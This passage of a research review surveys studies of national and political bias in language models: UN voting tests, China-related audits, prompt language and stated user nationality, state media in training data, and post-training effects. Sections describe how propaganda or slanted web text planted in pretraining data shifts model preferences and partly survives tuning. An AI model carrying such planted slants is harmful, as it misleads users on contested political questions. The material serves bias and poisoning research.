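| DeepSeek | +0.79 | France | 0.41 | 1.46 |

All four models are farther from the United States than from any other permanent member, and DeepSeek, the Chinese model, is the closest of the four to it. If there were a simple home bias, the American models would be closer to the United States than DeepSeek is. The three American models also have their lowest agreement scores with the United States, but DeepSeek has its lowest with China. No model is closest to its maker's government on either measure.

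Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, offer a partial check. They had four models vote on 5,602 General Assembly roll calls from 1946 to 2012 as the delegate of an unnamed country, and measured agreement beyond what chance would produce. DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini all disagreed with China and agreed slightly with the United States. Gemini disagreed with the United States, which ranked 181st of 200 delegations by agreement with the model. Both studies found that Gemini is far from the United States and that DeepSeek does not vote like China. Their results for OpenAI's models differ, but they tested different OpenAI models and worded the task differently.

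### One outlook, or four?

The models all differ from the United States in how they vote, but they don't share one position. DeepSeek and GPT-5 are 60 points apart in how often they support the same resolutions, which we would not expect if shared web text gave every model the same outlook. The models look more alike on the line, where the widest gap between any two of them is 0.95, smaller than the gap between any of them and the United States.

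Even DeepSeek's position needs care. Chupilkin picked out 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported them. Subtracting these from the totals gives each model's approximate support for the rest:

| Model | Support where the US opposed and China and Russia supported | Support for all other resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.1% | 98.1% |
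| Gemini | 83.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 65.2% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek | 36.1% | 38.9% |

A model that favored the American position should support the first group much less often than the second. Claude Sonnet supports the first group 20 points less often, mostly because it abstains, while DeepSeek supports both groups at nearly the same rate. Because the United States opposes so many resolutions, a model that opposes many of them for any reason will tend to look closer to the American position. DeepSeek may therefore place near France more because it often votes no than because it favors Western positions.

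The closeness of the other three models, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet, to Russia is just as easy to misread. They are near the middle of the Assembly, and Russia is the permanent member closest to the middle. Zero on the line is the average voter, and Russia's average position for these years must be within about 0.2 of it. In Chupilkin's earlier test, models from the same three makers scored a policy lower when China or Russia endorsed it, so models can agree with a text Russia voted for and still mark a policy down when Russia's name is on it.

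### Principles and strategy

Chupilkin's explanation is that models follow the principles states proclaim rather than the strategies they pursue. In 2020 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2. It calls hunger an outrage and contains provisions on trade, technology transfer and the duties of states. All four models supported it, and the United States voted against. A 2024 resolution on an arms race in outer space calls for peaceful use and verifiable treaties, but its preamble welcomes a draft treaty from China and Russia. All four models supported that too, while 50 states opposed it. A government votes on everything a resolution involves, including the precedent it sets and who sponsors it, which a model with no country to represent has little reason to take into account.

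American diplomats also distinguish between supporting a principle and voting for a resolution. In 2011 the United States rejected any reading of a right-to-food resolution that would give states particular obligations beyond their borders, but noted that it was the largest donor of food aid. In its *Long Form Explanation of Position with Respect to All Resolutions* (2025), the United States Mission to the United Nations wrote that its "no" votes "did not signal an argument over the merits of certain noble causes." One of the resolutions it listed was on Palestinian self-determination, and all four models had supported the previous year's text on that subject. By this account, a model and the American government could agree about a principle and still vote differently.

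The explanation is plausible for GPT-5 and Gemini, but the design makes it hard to test. The prompt tells models to judge the substance and not to take a national role, which removes most of the reasons for strategic voting. The set also contains only resolutions that passed, so a model that follows principles and a model that agrees with official-sounding text would give nearly the same answers. Chupilkin acknowledges this selection of resolutions and the possibility that models are reluctant to reject such language. Rewriting some resolutions to say the opposite, as Guey and colleagues did with their claims about US–China disputes, would help to distinguish these two kinds of model. DeepSeek's answers are a problem for the explanation either way, since it presumably learned the same principles and still opposed 44.8 percent of the resolutions. Each model also answered only once per resolution,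 in English.

The General Assembly rarely votes on Taiwan, Tibet or Xinjiang, where the studies of home bias found some of the widest gaps between Chinese and American models. Germani and Spitale included Taiwan's sovereignty, and their models agreed least on that topic. DeepSeek and Grok, an American model, differed on Taiwan despite their shared training text. With the sources hidden, DeepSeek's average agreement was 92 percent with its own statements on Taiwan and 56 percent with Grok's. When the researchers then told DeepSeek that it had written one of Grok's pro-independence statements, its agreement with that statement fell from 50 percent to zero. DeepSeek gave the reason that the statement contradicted the One-China policy.

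## The view that models follow the language and setting of the prompt

DeepSeek gave different answers about Taiwan when the same statements carried a different byline. People who hold the third view think language models generally work this way. To predict how a text continues, a model has to pick up what kind of text it is, which depends partly on who wrote it and for whom. Post-training then rewards answers that suit the person asking. A model trained like this may treat a question in Chinese as coming from a reader in mainland China and answer from the standpoint that reader would expect.

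If models follow the language and setting of the prompt, a model that gives a partisan answer is playing a role that nobody asked for. It would take the other side for a different user, as a lawyer argues for whichever client hires them, so its answers would not be evidence of loyalty to a country.

The language of a prompt could also change a model's answer without the model guessing anything about the user. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model relies more on evidence from the language of the prompt. Turkish documents may more often support Turkey's position on the Aegean islands, and Greek documents may more often support Greece's, so a model could answer differently in the two languages. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change the apparent user and keep the language the same.

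### Twenty-five models on China

Ozerov did this in October 2026 for Vals AI, which tests AI models. The study covered ten Chinese models, eleven American ones, and one each from Canada, France, Germany and South Korea. Ozerov asked them hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. Some were about facts, some invited an opinion, and some were about how things ought to be. The models answered in their own words in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian and Spanish.

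The scores run from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and mixed answers count as 0. Refusals are harder to score, so readers of the published charts can count them as 0, count them as +1 or leave them out.

The maker's country clearly mattered. The six most pro-China models were all Chinese (DeepSeek R1, Qwen3.8 Max, Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3), and the eleven least pro-China models all came from other countries, with Grok 4.7 last. In the middle of the ranking, South Korea's Solar Pro 4 came seventh, and three American models were more pro-China than the Chinese MiMo V2.6 Pro. Of the 110 possible pairs of one Chinese and one American model, the Chinese model was more pro-China in 106.

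Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favorable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. They were also slightly more pro-China in Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, than in Traditional ones, which people use mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Script had a much stronger effect in an earlier multiple-choice version of the test.

Ozerov then added a system prompt that placed the model inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia, Taiwan or an unnamed country. Telling models that they were working in the United States generally made them less pro-China. Some models were also more favorable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. The questions and their language had not changed, so evidence specific to a language can't explain this result. The models may have responded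 to a guess about who the user was or whose laws applied.

The software around a model also affected its answers. Ozerov ran Chinese models inside two harnesses, programs that let a model work as a coding agent. The models typically refused less, endorsed official positions less often and leaned less toward China. On the cue view, this is because a programming tool doesn't resemble a public chatbot for Chinese users. But the harnesses' extra instructions might just weaken habits the model learned for ordinary chat.

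Forcing models to answer yes or no also changed the results, sometimes substantially, and led models to reason much more often about which answer the test expected. The forced choice may therefore itself be a cue. Chupilkin also found an effect of format in the experiment on identical policies with different backers. When the prompt required a short justification, DeepSeek began to rate policies much lower if they had Chinese or Russian backing, while Gemini's penalties shrank and GPT-5 changed only modestly. A request for reasons gives no information about the user's nationality, so a model can change its answer without changing its standpoint.

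Some partisan wording appeared in tasks that weren't about politics. Ozerov found that models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China.

### Why Chinese models react more to Chinese

Ozerov found much larger differences between languages in Chinese models than in American ones. This is hard to explain if models only follow cues in the prompt, because a question in Chinese is the same cue for a Chinese model as for an American one.

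Part of the difference could come from how log-odds convert to percentages. Suppose a cue adds 1 to the log-odds of a pro-China answer. The share of such answers would rise from 50 to 73 percent in one model, but only from 5 to about 13 percent in another. Most of the American models are near the bottom of Ozerov's order, so an equally strong cue could move their scores less.

Arithmetic can't explain why models shifted in opposite directions, though. In the writing test of *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, switching from English to Chinese made both American models more positive about US issues and both Chinese models less positive.

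Bladon and Bent also found that a language's effect depends on the model. All four of their Chinese-made models became less favorable to China in French, and the chat version of France's Mistral favored France only in French. These results fit the view that prompting in a language shifts a model toward that language's country, but the Chinese model Baichuan became mildly less favorable to China in Chinese. Qwen's log-odds in favor of China were already +2.91 in English, which left little room for Chinese to raise them.

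The cue view can fit these results if the maker also has an influence. A Chinese company has good reason to take the most care over its model's answers in Chinese, since its domestic users and regulators will read them. The model could then learn official positions mainly as the right way to answer in Chinese. The prompt would determine when the model responds to a cue, but the strength of the response would depend on the maker. I find this more plausible than a pure cue account, but it means accepting that training origin matters.

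The size of the difference is still uncertain. Guey and colleagues found that prompting in Mandarin shifted the answers of American and Chinese models by about the same amount. But they tested older models and used fixed agreement scales, and Ozerov's results show that answer format can matter a good deal.

### One war in 112 languages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested how much the prompt's language can change a model's answers when the maker's country stays the same. Three American models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. They did this ten times in each of 112 languages, without being given a national role. Subtracting average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones gives a balance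 between −100 and +100.

The balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Chupilkin also averaged the results across each country's languages and compared them with a survey of 35 countries. The models' answers tended to be less pro-Ukrainian in the languages of countries where more people view Russia favorably, with a correlation of 0.57. One explanation is that each side's messages spread through the text that makers train their models on. Evidence on Chinese state media suggests this can happen.

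Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, had the balance closest to zero, at −27. Training data probably contains little Sango, and a model that understands a statement poorly may give a middling answer, which would also pull the balance toward zero. This explanation is less likely for Russian and Mandarin, which both have plenty of text.

Even so, the models favored Ukraine in every language, though less when asked in Russian than in Ukrainian. If they treated a question in Russian as a request for the Russian government's view, they should have favored Russia when answering it.

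Many positions also stay the same under other prompts. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested nine models on 24 issues, with methods that included adding arguments to the prompt and, for some issues, changing its language. In 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs, the model's position never changed.

### World leaders in English and Mandarin

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked eight models 39 survey questions about the leaders of 197 countries, such as whether the model approved of a leader's handling of the economy. The models had to choose from a four-point scale, which the researchers converted so that −1 is the least favorable score and +1 the most. They then averaged the scores for authoritarian and democratic leaders:

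| Model | Authoritarian leaders, English | Authoritarian leaders, Mandarin | Democratic leaders, English | Democratic leaders, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (US) | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | −0.09 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | +0.06 | +0.15 | +0.21 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (US) | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.21 |
| Grok 3 (US) | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.19 | +0.24 |
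| DeepSeek V3 (China) | +0.02 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3 (China) | −0.08 | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| Ministral-8B (France) | −0.21 | +0.28 | −0.02 | +0.31 |

All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin, which is consistent with the cue view, but six of them also rated democratic leaders higher. On average, Mandarin raised the scores of authoritarian leaders by 0.17 and those of democratic leaders by 0.10. More than half of the increase for authoritarian leaders may therefore reflect a general tendency to rate leaders higher in Mandarin, rather than favor toward China. The gap between the two kinds of leader narrowed in six models and widened slightly in Gemini and Grok. Claude and Grok often refused to answer, so their figures are less reliable.

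Chinese models didn't stand out here as they did in Ozerov's study. The gap narrowed most in the French model, then in DeepSeek, while Qwen changed about as much as Llama. The researchers also used the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes with statements such as "An insult to our honor should always be punished." Every model agreed with the statements more in Mandarin, but the increase was statistically significant only for three American models and the French one.

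Naming a nationality can also act as a cue. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked models for a role model of each of 222 nationalities, 67 percent of the political figures named for countries under authoritarian rule were themselves authoritarian. Claude, for example, named Fidel Castro for Cuba. The models seem to have answered partly with the figures each country celebrates, as the cue view predicts.

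### Taiwan's status in two languages

Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions to 17 models in English and Traditional Chinese, among them "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?" Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, passed an answer if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and contained none of a list of phrases associated with Beijing's claim. Adding up the models gives these totals:

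| Models | Passed in Traditional Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| 10 American | 81 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| 6 Chinese | 15 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| 1 French | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The maker's country made a far larger difference than the language. The American models did slightly worse in Chinese, as we would expect if models followed the language of the prompt, while the Chinese models did slightly worse in English. Most of the Chinese models' difference came from DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English.

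Ko suggests that Chinese companies may be tuning their models' English answers to spread Beijing's position abroad, but calls this speculative. Another explanation is that the models are responding to the language of the prompt. Traditional characters suggest a reader in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so a model that adapts to its reader might well be more careful about Taiwan in that script. Ko didn't test Simplified Chinese, which would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

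These differences may be due to chance or to the scoring, however. DeepSeek Chat's result changed on four questions, all in the same direction, which would happen one time in eight if either direction were equally likely. Ko reports the difference as just significant, using an approximation that is unreliable for so few questions. Under the list of phrases, an answer could also fail for reporting Beijing's claim without endorsing it. This matters for the American models because their failed answers in Chinese referred more often to the perspective of the People's Republic.

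### Users who state their nationality

If models adapt to the user, telling them the user's nationality should be a simple way to get their support. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Poli-Bias*, a larger study of how evenly models apply international law. They wrote scenarios in which one country commits a crime against another, then swapped the countries and kept every other fact the same. In one scenario, UN monitors find that Armenia's armed forces have recruited children from Azerbaijan. Models had to classify the crime, rate its severity, or defend one of the two countries.

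In the nationality test, the prompt began with a line such as "I'm a law student from Armenia." Another version made the student a citizen of the victim country, and a neutral version said only "I'm a law student." The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the answers without seeing these lines. Each model's index is the share of pairs in which the answer moved toward the user's country, minus the share in which it moved away:

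| Model | Toward the user's country | Away from it | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (China) | 21% | 9% | 0.12 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (China) | 33% | 23% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (China) | 21% | 15% | 0.06 |
| Gemma-4-31B (US) | 20% | 14% | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (US) | 12% | 7% | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (France) | 26% | 21% | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (US) | 23% | 20% | 0.03 |

Only the index for the larger Qwen model is statistically significant. The answers to the two students did differ a good deal, by an average of 2.1 to 4.2 points on a 15-point scale of how unequally two answers treat the countries. But answers to the neutral student differed from the others by about as much, so much of this difference may come from changing any words in the prompt.

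These results count against the claim that models simply flatter the user's nation, but a narrower version of it could still be true. Both Qwen models were softer on the aggressor when the student came from the aggressor country than when the student was neutral, while no model became significantly harsher when the student came from the victim country. The test was also in English and asked for legal analysis, and half of the tasks already told the model which side to defend. A user who asks for an opinion about a dispute might get more accommodating answers.

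Martorell and colleagues found no general tendency for models to favor the user's country either. When the system prompt gave the user's nationality, models refused requests for power somewhat more often if the user came from China or one of its allies. This happened even with requests that shifted no power.

The larger *Poli-Bias* study found uneven treatment even when no user had stated a nationality. Both Qwen models were more uneven in scenarios involving China than in other conflicts, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. The difference was at most 0.55 points for the other models, including MiniMax, which is also Chinese, so this looks more like a feature of Qwen than of Chinese models in general. The scores measure inconsistency, so they don't show that Qwen took China's side.

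Across all seven models, 76 percent of the answers that favored either the United States or China favored the United States. Some of that preference may come from the judge. In a smaller sample, the figure fell from 79 to 54 percent when Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from the judge.

### What the view predicts for national roles

An instruction to play a country is a much stronger cue than a language or the location of a company. If models mainly follow cues, American-made and Chinese-made models should play Beijing in much the same way, and Washington too. The language of the prompt should matter less than usual, because the role already specifies whose standpoint to take. Salnikov and colleagues found that American, Chinese and Russian models told to answer as Chinese patriots nearly always chose the Chinese account, which fits this prediction. But those models were choosing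 between two finished texts, which is much easier than running a country's policy through a crisis.

The home-bias view predicts that a model will still lean somewhat toward its maker's country when it plays a national role. Suppose testers score every decision from −1 (best for Washington) to +1 (best for Beijing). On the cue view, both models might average +0.8 as Beijing and −0.8 as Washington. On the home-bias view, the Chinese-made model might average +0.9 as Beijing but only −0.5 as Washington, and the American-made model +0.5 as Beijing and −0.9 as Washington. Both models would still be following their instructions, but each would play its maker's government more effectively than it played the rival government.

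The two views differ most clearly when a Chinese-made model plays Washington in a crisis over Taiwan. If models have a home bias, the Chinese-made model should serve Washington less well than an American-made model does, in both English and Chinese. If the prompt's language interferes with the role, both models should do worse in Chinese than in English. If Chinese makers mainly train their models in how to answer in Chinese, the Chinese-made model should do worse than the American one in Chinese but about as well in English.

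## Whether national leanings come from web text, state media or later tuning

Some researchers think a model picks up a national leaning during pre-training, from what the web contains about each country. Others think its maker adds the leaning in post-training, intentionally or not. If a model answers differently in Chinese, for example, the Chinese text it learned from may differ from the text in other languages, or its maker may have tuned its Chinese answers separately.

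If national leanings come from web text, the same leanings should appear in Chinese and American models, because companies in both countries pre-train on much of the same text. A government could then influence foreign models by putting enough of its own material online. If leanings come from post-training, they should differ from maker to maker, and a company could change them without training a new model from scratch.

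Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about where national leanings come from. Waight, Yang and colleagues conclude in *State media control influences large language models* that governments already influence models through their training text. Bladon and Bent conclude that national leanings originate in post-training.

### Press freedom and the national language

The broadest of the six studies by Waight and colleagues covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its national language's speakers, so most text in that language comes from people under one country's media rules. The researchers asked four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus) 4,941 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders, once in the national language and once in English. They translated each pair of answers into the same language, and another model judged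 which answer was more favorable to the country.

Where the press was less free, as in Turkmenistan and Vietnam, the answer in the national language was more often the more favorable of the two. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, the Claude models were about equally favorable in both languages, and the OpenAI models were somewhat less favorable in the national language. The pattern generally did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States in the same languages, so these languages don't simply make models more favorable to every government.

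This is only a correlation. Countries that control their press also differ from others in how much text they put online and in what their citizens think of the government. The researchers have since repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and *Cross-National Audit* reports the same overall pattern. But repeating the test can't rule out the other explanations, so the argument depends on showing how state media could get into a model and change its answers.

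### State media in the training data

Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They searched for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86 percent involved copying, and the other 95 percent.

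About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on which one was mentioned. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied most of the scripted text, so a maker that blocked the known government and news sites would still collect most of it.

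The state media matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but that comparison includes copies of state media text on any website and only Wikipedia's own pages. Counting copies of Wikipedia text in the same way lowers the ratio to 12 to 1.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models' answers. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. The models came close for 3 to 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Their training data therefore almost certainly included the state's wording. But a model can memorize a slogan without favoring the view it expresses.

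### Training a model on scripted news

Of the six studies, only the one by Waight and colleagues changes the training text and measures the result. They took Llama 2 13b, an open American model that had been trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on Chinese documents. One copy was trained on news articles scripted by the government, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text without the state material. The researchers then tuned every copy on the same instructions, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions.

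GPT-4o compared answers to 144 questions about China from copies of a model that had received both extra text and tuning with answers from one that had received only the tuning. If the extra text had made no difference, each model would have given the more favorable answer about half the time. The copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles did so almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web text also made the answers more favorable, but by less.

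The change could be large. For example, when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it said no and called China a democracy. The copy trained on ordinary web text still described an autocratic state.

The experiment shows that scripted news can cause a leaning, and the researchers found the same effect in Llama 3.1. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Llama 2's training data included little other Chinese text to balance the new articles, which were added last. Recently added documents influence a model more, as the researchers explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. In ordinary pre-training, scripted news would be scattered among trillions of other words.

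The effect was strongest in Chinese, but questions in Japanese also drew more favorable answers about China, as did questions in Korean to a lesser extent. Answers in Russian and Spanish changed less. Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, so a model breaks text in the two languages into some of the same pieces. The studies of prompt language left open why the language of a question changes the answer. The Japanese result suggests that at least part of the effect comes from the text a model has learned from, because a model trying to please its reader would have no reason to favor Beijing in Japanese.

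### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models had learned from state media in the same way, they should also be more favorable to China when prompted in Chinese. Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants compare GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages, without knowing which was which. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China, against 52.8 percent for questions about other countries. With a model as the judge, the figure for China ranged from 69 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88 percent for Claude Opus. Questions that real users asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results.

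These audits show only a correlation between state media and the commercial models' answers, because nobody varied the models' training data. Ordinary Chinese writers may also describe their country more warmly than English-language writers do. The training experiment suggests that scripted news has an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese text, but it can't show how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from each.

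The newer results also include a difference between models that shared web text can't easily explain. In *Model Audit*, the researchers' test of nine recent models, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer in Chinese was more favorable to China than its answer in English only 59 percent of the time. The gap was small because the model was already strongly pro-China in English, where it described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy." In *Cross-Model Audit*, a companion test that compares models in the same language, it had about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favorable answer about China. American models also learn from the Chinese web but don't come close to this, so either DeepSeek's pre-training text is very different or later training shifts its answers.

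### Base models and chat models

Bladon and Bent looked for the effect of post-training by comparing seven open models before it (the base versions) and after it (the chat versions). The models were Mistral from France, Llama and Gemma from the United States, and Qwen, Baichuan, Yi and GLM from China. Each model judged which country had acted more justifiably, or less justifiably, in 79 short stories of 13 types, including border skirmishes, espionage and trade disputes. They filled in the stories with pairs of real countries, 28 pairs drawn from eight countries, and translated everything into French and Chinese.

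Each question was asked with the countries in both orders, because models often prefer one answer letter. Suppose a model favors China by 1.5 in log-odds and also favors the letter A by 0.5. Its measured preference for China is 2.0 when China is answer A and 1.0 when China is answer B. Averaging the two cancels the effect of the letter and gives 1.5.

The main analysis uses only the 31 stories for which asking the opposite question reversed the preference in at least 70 percent of model-language combinations. With a 50 percent threshold, all but four stories qualified, and the direction of the results did not change.

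These are the log-odds in favor of China for the four Chinese-made models, in English:

| Model | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu AI) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Post-training moved the models of six out of seven makers toward the maker's own country or region. Qwen's base model was close to neutral, while its chat model favored China by about 18 to 1. Baichuan and GLM also moved toward China, though both ended near zero. Yi was the exception and moved slightly away from China. All three Western models moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04.

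For the Western models, though, this "direction" only means away from China, not necessarily toward home. The Western chat models disfavored China least when the other country was the United States, and more when it was Indonesia, Canada or Australia. An American home bias should produce the opposite pattern.

Qwen's preference for China also depended on the opponent. It was +4.34 against the United States and +4.39 against Japan, but only +0.78 against Indonesia. The average preference was almost the same for politically sensitive types of story, such as sovereignty disputes (+3.10), as for more routine ones, such as airspace and maritime incidents (+3.09). If Alibaba had only taught the model China's official position on a few disputes, the preference should have been weaker in the routine stories.

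In French, the score of Mistral's chat model for favoring France rose from −1.46 to +0.45, the largest such change in the study. Bladon and Bent describe this as the only case of a chat model favoring France, but their French results are also positive for five other models, including Google's Gemma at +0.57. A French prompt therefore seems to help France in models from other countries as well.

### Invented countries

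A model might favor China in these stories because it draws on real events, such as past airspace incidents in which China had the better case. To rule this out, Bladon and Bent repeated the test with eight invented countries. Four had names that suggest a language or region: Chinese (Zhaodong), English (Bretherland), Arabic (Al-Nuriyah) and Slavic (Korvachev). The other four names, including Terluna and Melvoni, were meant to suggest no particular place.

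Of the eight countries, Qwen's chat model favored Zhaodong most, at +0.88, and Bretherland least, at −1.03. Mistral favored Bretherland most and rated Zhaodong well below neutral. Both countries are fictional, so the models must have been responding to their names.

The preferences for fictional countries are weaker than those for real ones, so memories of real events may play some part. Pre-training must also contribute, because a model needs to have read many Chinese names to recognize that Zhaodong sounds like one. Designers who use fictional countries to keep national loyalties out of a wargame could bring them back through the names they choose.

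### What seven pairs can show

Seven makers are too few to establish a pattern. If post-training moved each model at random, at least six of the seven would move the same way, either in line with their makers or against them, one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also counts the size of each change gives p = 0.032, but much of that result comes from Qwen. GLM is also doubtful, because its supposed base model behaved unlike all the others, and Bladon and Bent suspect that it had already seen some instruction data. Without GLM, the count is five out of six, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time.

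Only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China, and its preference depended on how it answered. When Qwen had to give one or two sentences of reasoning before choosing, its log-odds fell to +0.84, and it chose China and the other country about equally often. Reasoning made some other models lean further away from China. Gemma went from −1.01 to −4.65, and the Chinese model GLM from −0.10 to −2.47. A user who reads a full answer might therefore see a very different leaning from the one the forced choice measures.

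All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. The stories also had to make sense for any two countries, which ruled out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tiananmen. Other studies found the widest gaps between Chinese and American models on these topics, so the test could have missed a strong leaning in Baichuan or Yi.

The most important limit is that base models have had no training in answering questions, so a neutral score could mean that a model has no preference or that the test failed to bring one out. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers, A and B, a combined probability of only 0.04 percent, which makes its score nearly meaningless. Qwen's base model provides better evidence, because it put 99.8 percent of its probability on those answers and still showed no preference. But a model that hadn't understood the story could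 also put all its probability on A and B and look neutral.

### How both studies can be right

The two results are compatible if pre-training teaches a model how different countries describe the world and post-training influences which description it gives by default. The studies also measured different things. Waight and colleagues asked about Chinese leaders and institutions and found the clearest effects in Chinese, while Bladon and Bent based their main results on stories in English about clashes between countries. Chinese newspapers could teach a model to praise the National People's Congress, and Alibaba's tuning could teach the same model to side with China in a border skirmish.

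Bladon and Bent's own figures offer some support for the role of web text. All seven base models became more favorable to China when the stories were in Chinese, by 0.32 on average. If the language made no difference, all seven would move in the same direction only one time in 64. The average change was larger in the chat models, at 0.52, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). So the effect of language may come mostly from pre-training, even if the leaning in English does not.

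The experiment on scripted news also suggests that tuning plays a role. When Waight and colleagues translated their tuning instructions into Chinese, the scripted articles made less difference to the answers. The instructions' content stayed the same, so the language of post-training alone can change how much of an earlier leaning remains visible. It isn't clear which model changed, though, because the comparison model also received the Chinese instructions and may have become more favorable to China.

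In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a leaning survives tuning. They trained small models from scratch on web text that included traces of material favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the base models picked up the preference. After tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained none of the slanted material, about 40 percent of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15 percent in one about ten times as large. If national leanings behave similarly, much of what a large model absorbs from state media could fade before the public uses the model. However, state media covers far more topics than the slanted material in this study and keeps appearing in new training data.

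Post-training can also strengthen a leaning. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on answers to American survey questions typical of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the mixture in steps of 10 percentage points. When most of the examples came from one group, the models sided with that group even more often than the examples did, so a 70 percent share of Democratic answers would typically produce a model that sided with Democrats more than 70 percent of the time. This happened on questions that the tuning had covered, while answers to other questions moved less. A Chinese or American company whose sample answers were only slightly lopsided could therefore release a model with a stronger leaning than its staff had intended.

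In the same experiments, a second round of tuning on balanced sample answers brought the models back to about even. Tuning on pairs of better and worse answers was less effective, and removing a strong leaning took a clear majority of examples from the other side. The leanings also passed to smaller models trained on a tuned model's output, even when that output contained no opinion questions. American and Chinese companies train on each other's models, so some leanings may have spread between the two countries' models this way.

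Tuning a model in a country's language doesn't necessarily make it favor that country. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested open models that developers had adapted for Russian and Ukrainian users, and found no simple relationship between the source of the tuning text and how the models answered Russian disinformation. One explanation it offers is that Russian-language writers have argued against these narratives for decades, so Russian text contains many rebuttals as well as the claims. The content of the sample answers used in tuning may therefore matter more than their source.

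### Following one model through training

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model leaves out the stages of training in between. Bladon and Bent propose testing checkpoints, the versions a maker saves during training. Most companies keep these private, but the American Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its OLMo models. A researcher could run the same stories in English and Chinese on dozens of OLMo checkpoints. The score should move away from zero gradually during pre-training if the model absorbs a leaning from text, or stay flat and then jump in post-training if the leaning is added there.

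A jump would also appear if post-training only taught the model to reveal a preference it already had, so the test has to work equally well at every stage. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which tracks models' tendency to agree with users across 741 checkpoints, shows how to do this. Its prompts mark the speakers with plain labels that a base model can read, and it flags checkpoints that fail questions with known answers. For countries, such questions could include stories in which one side is plainly at fault. Graf and colleagues' measure would also help because it doesn't require the model to answer a question. They compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences that differed only in the companies' names.

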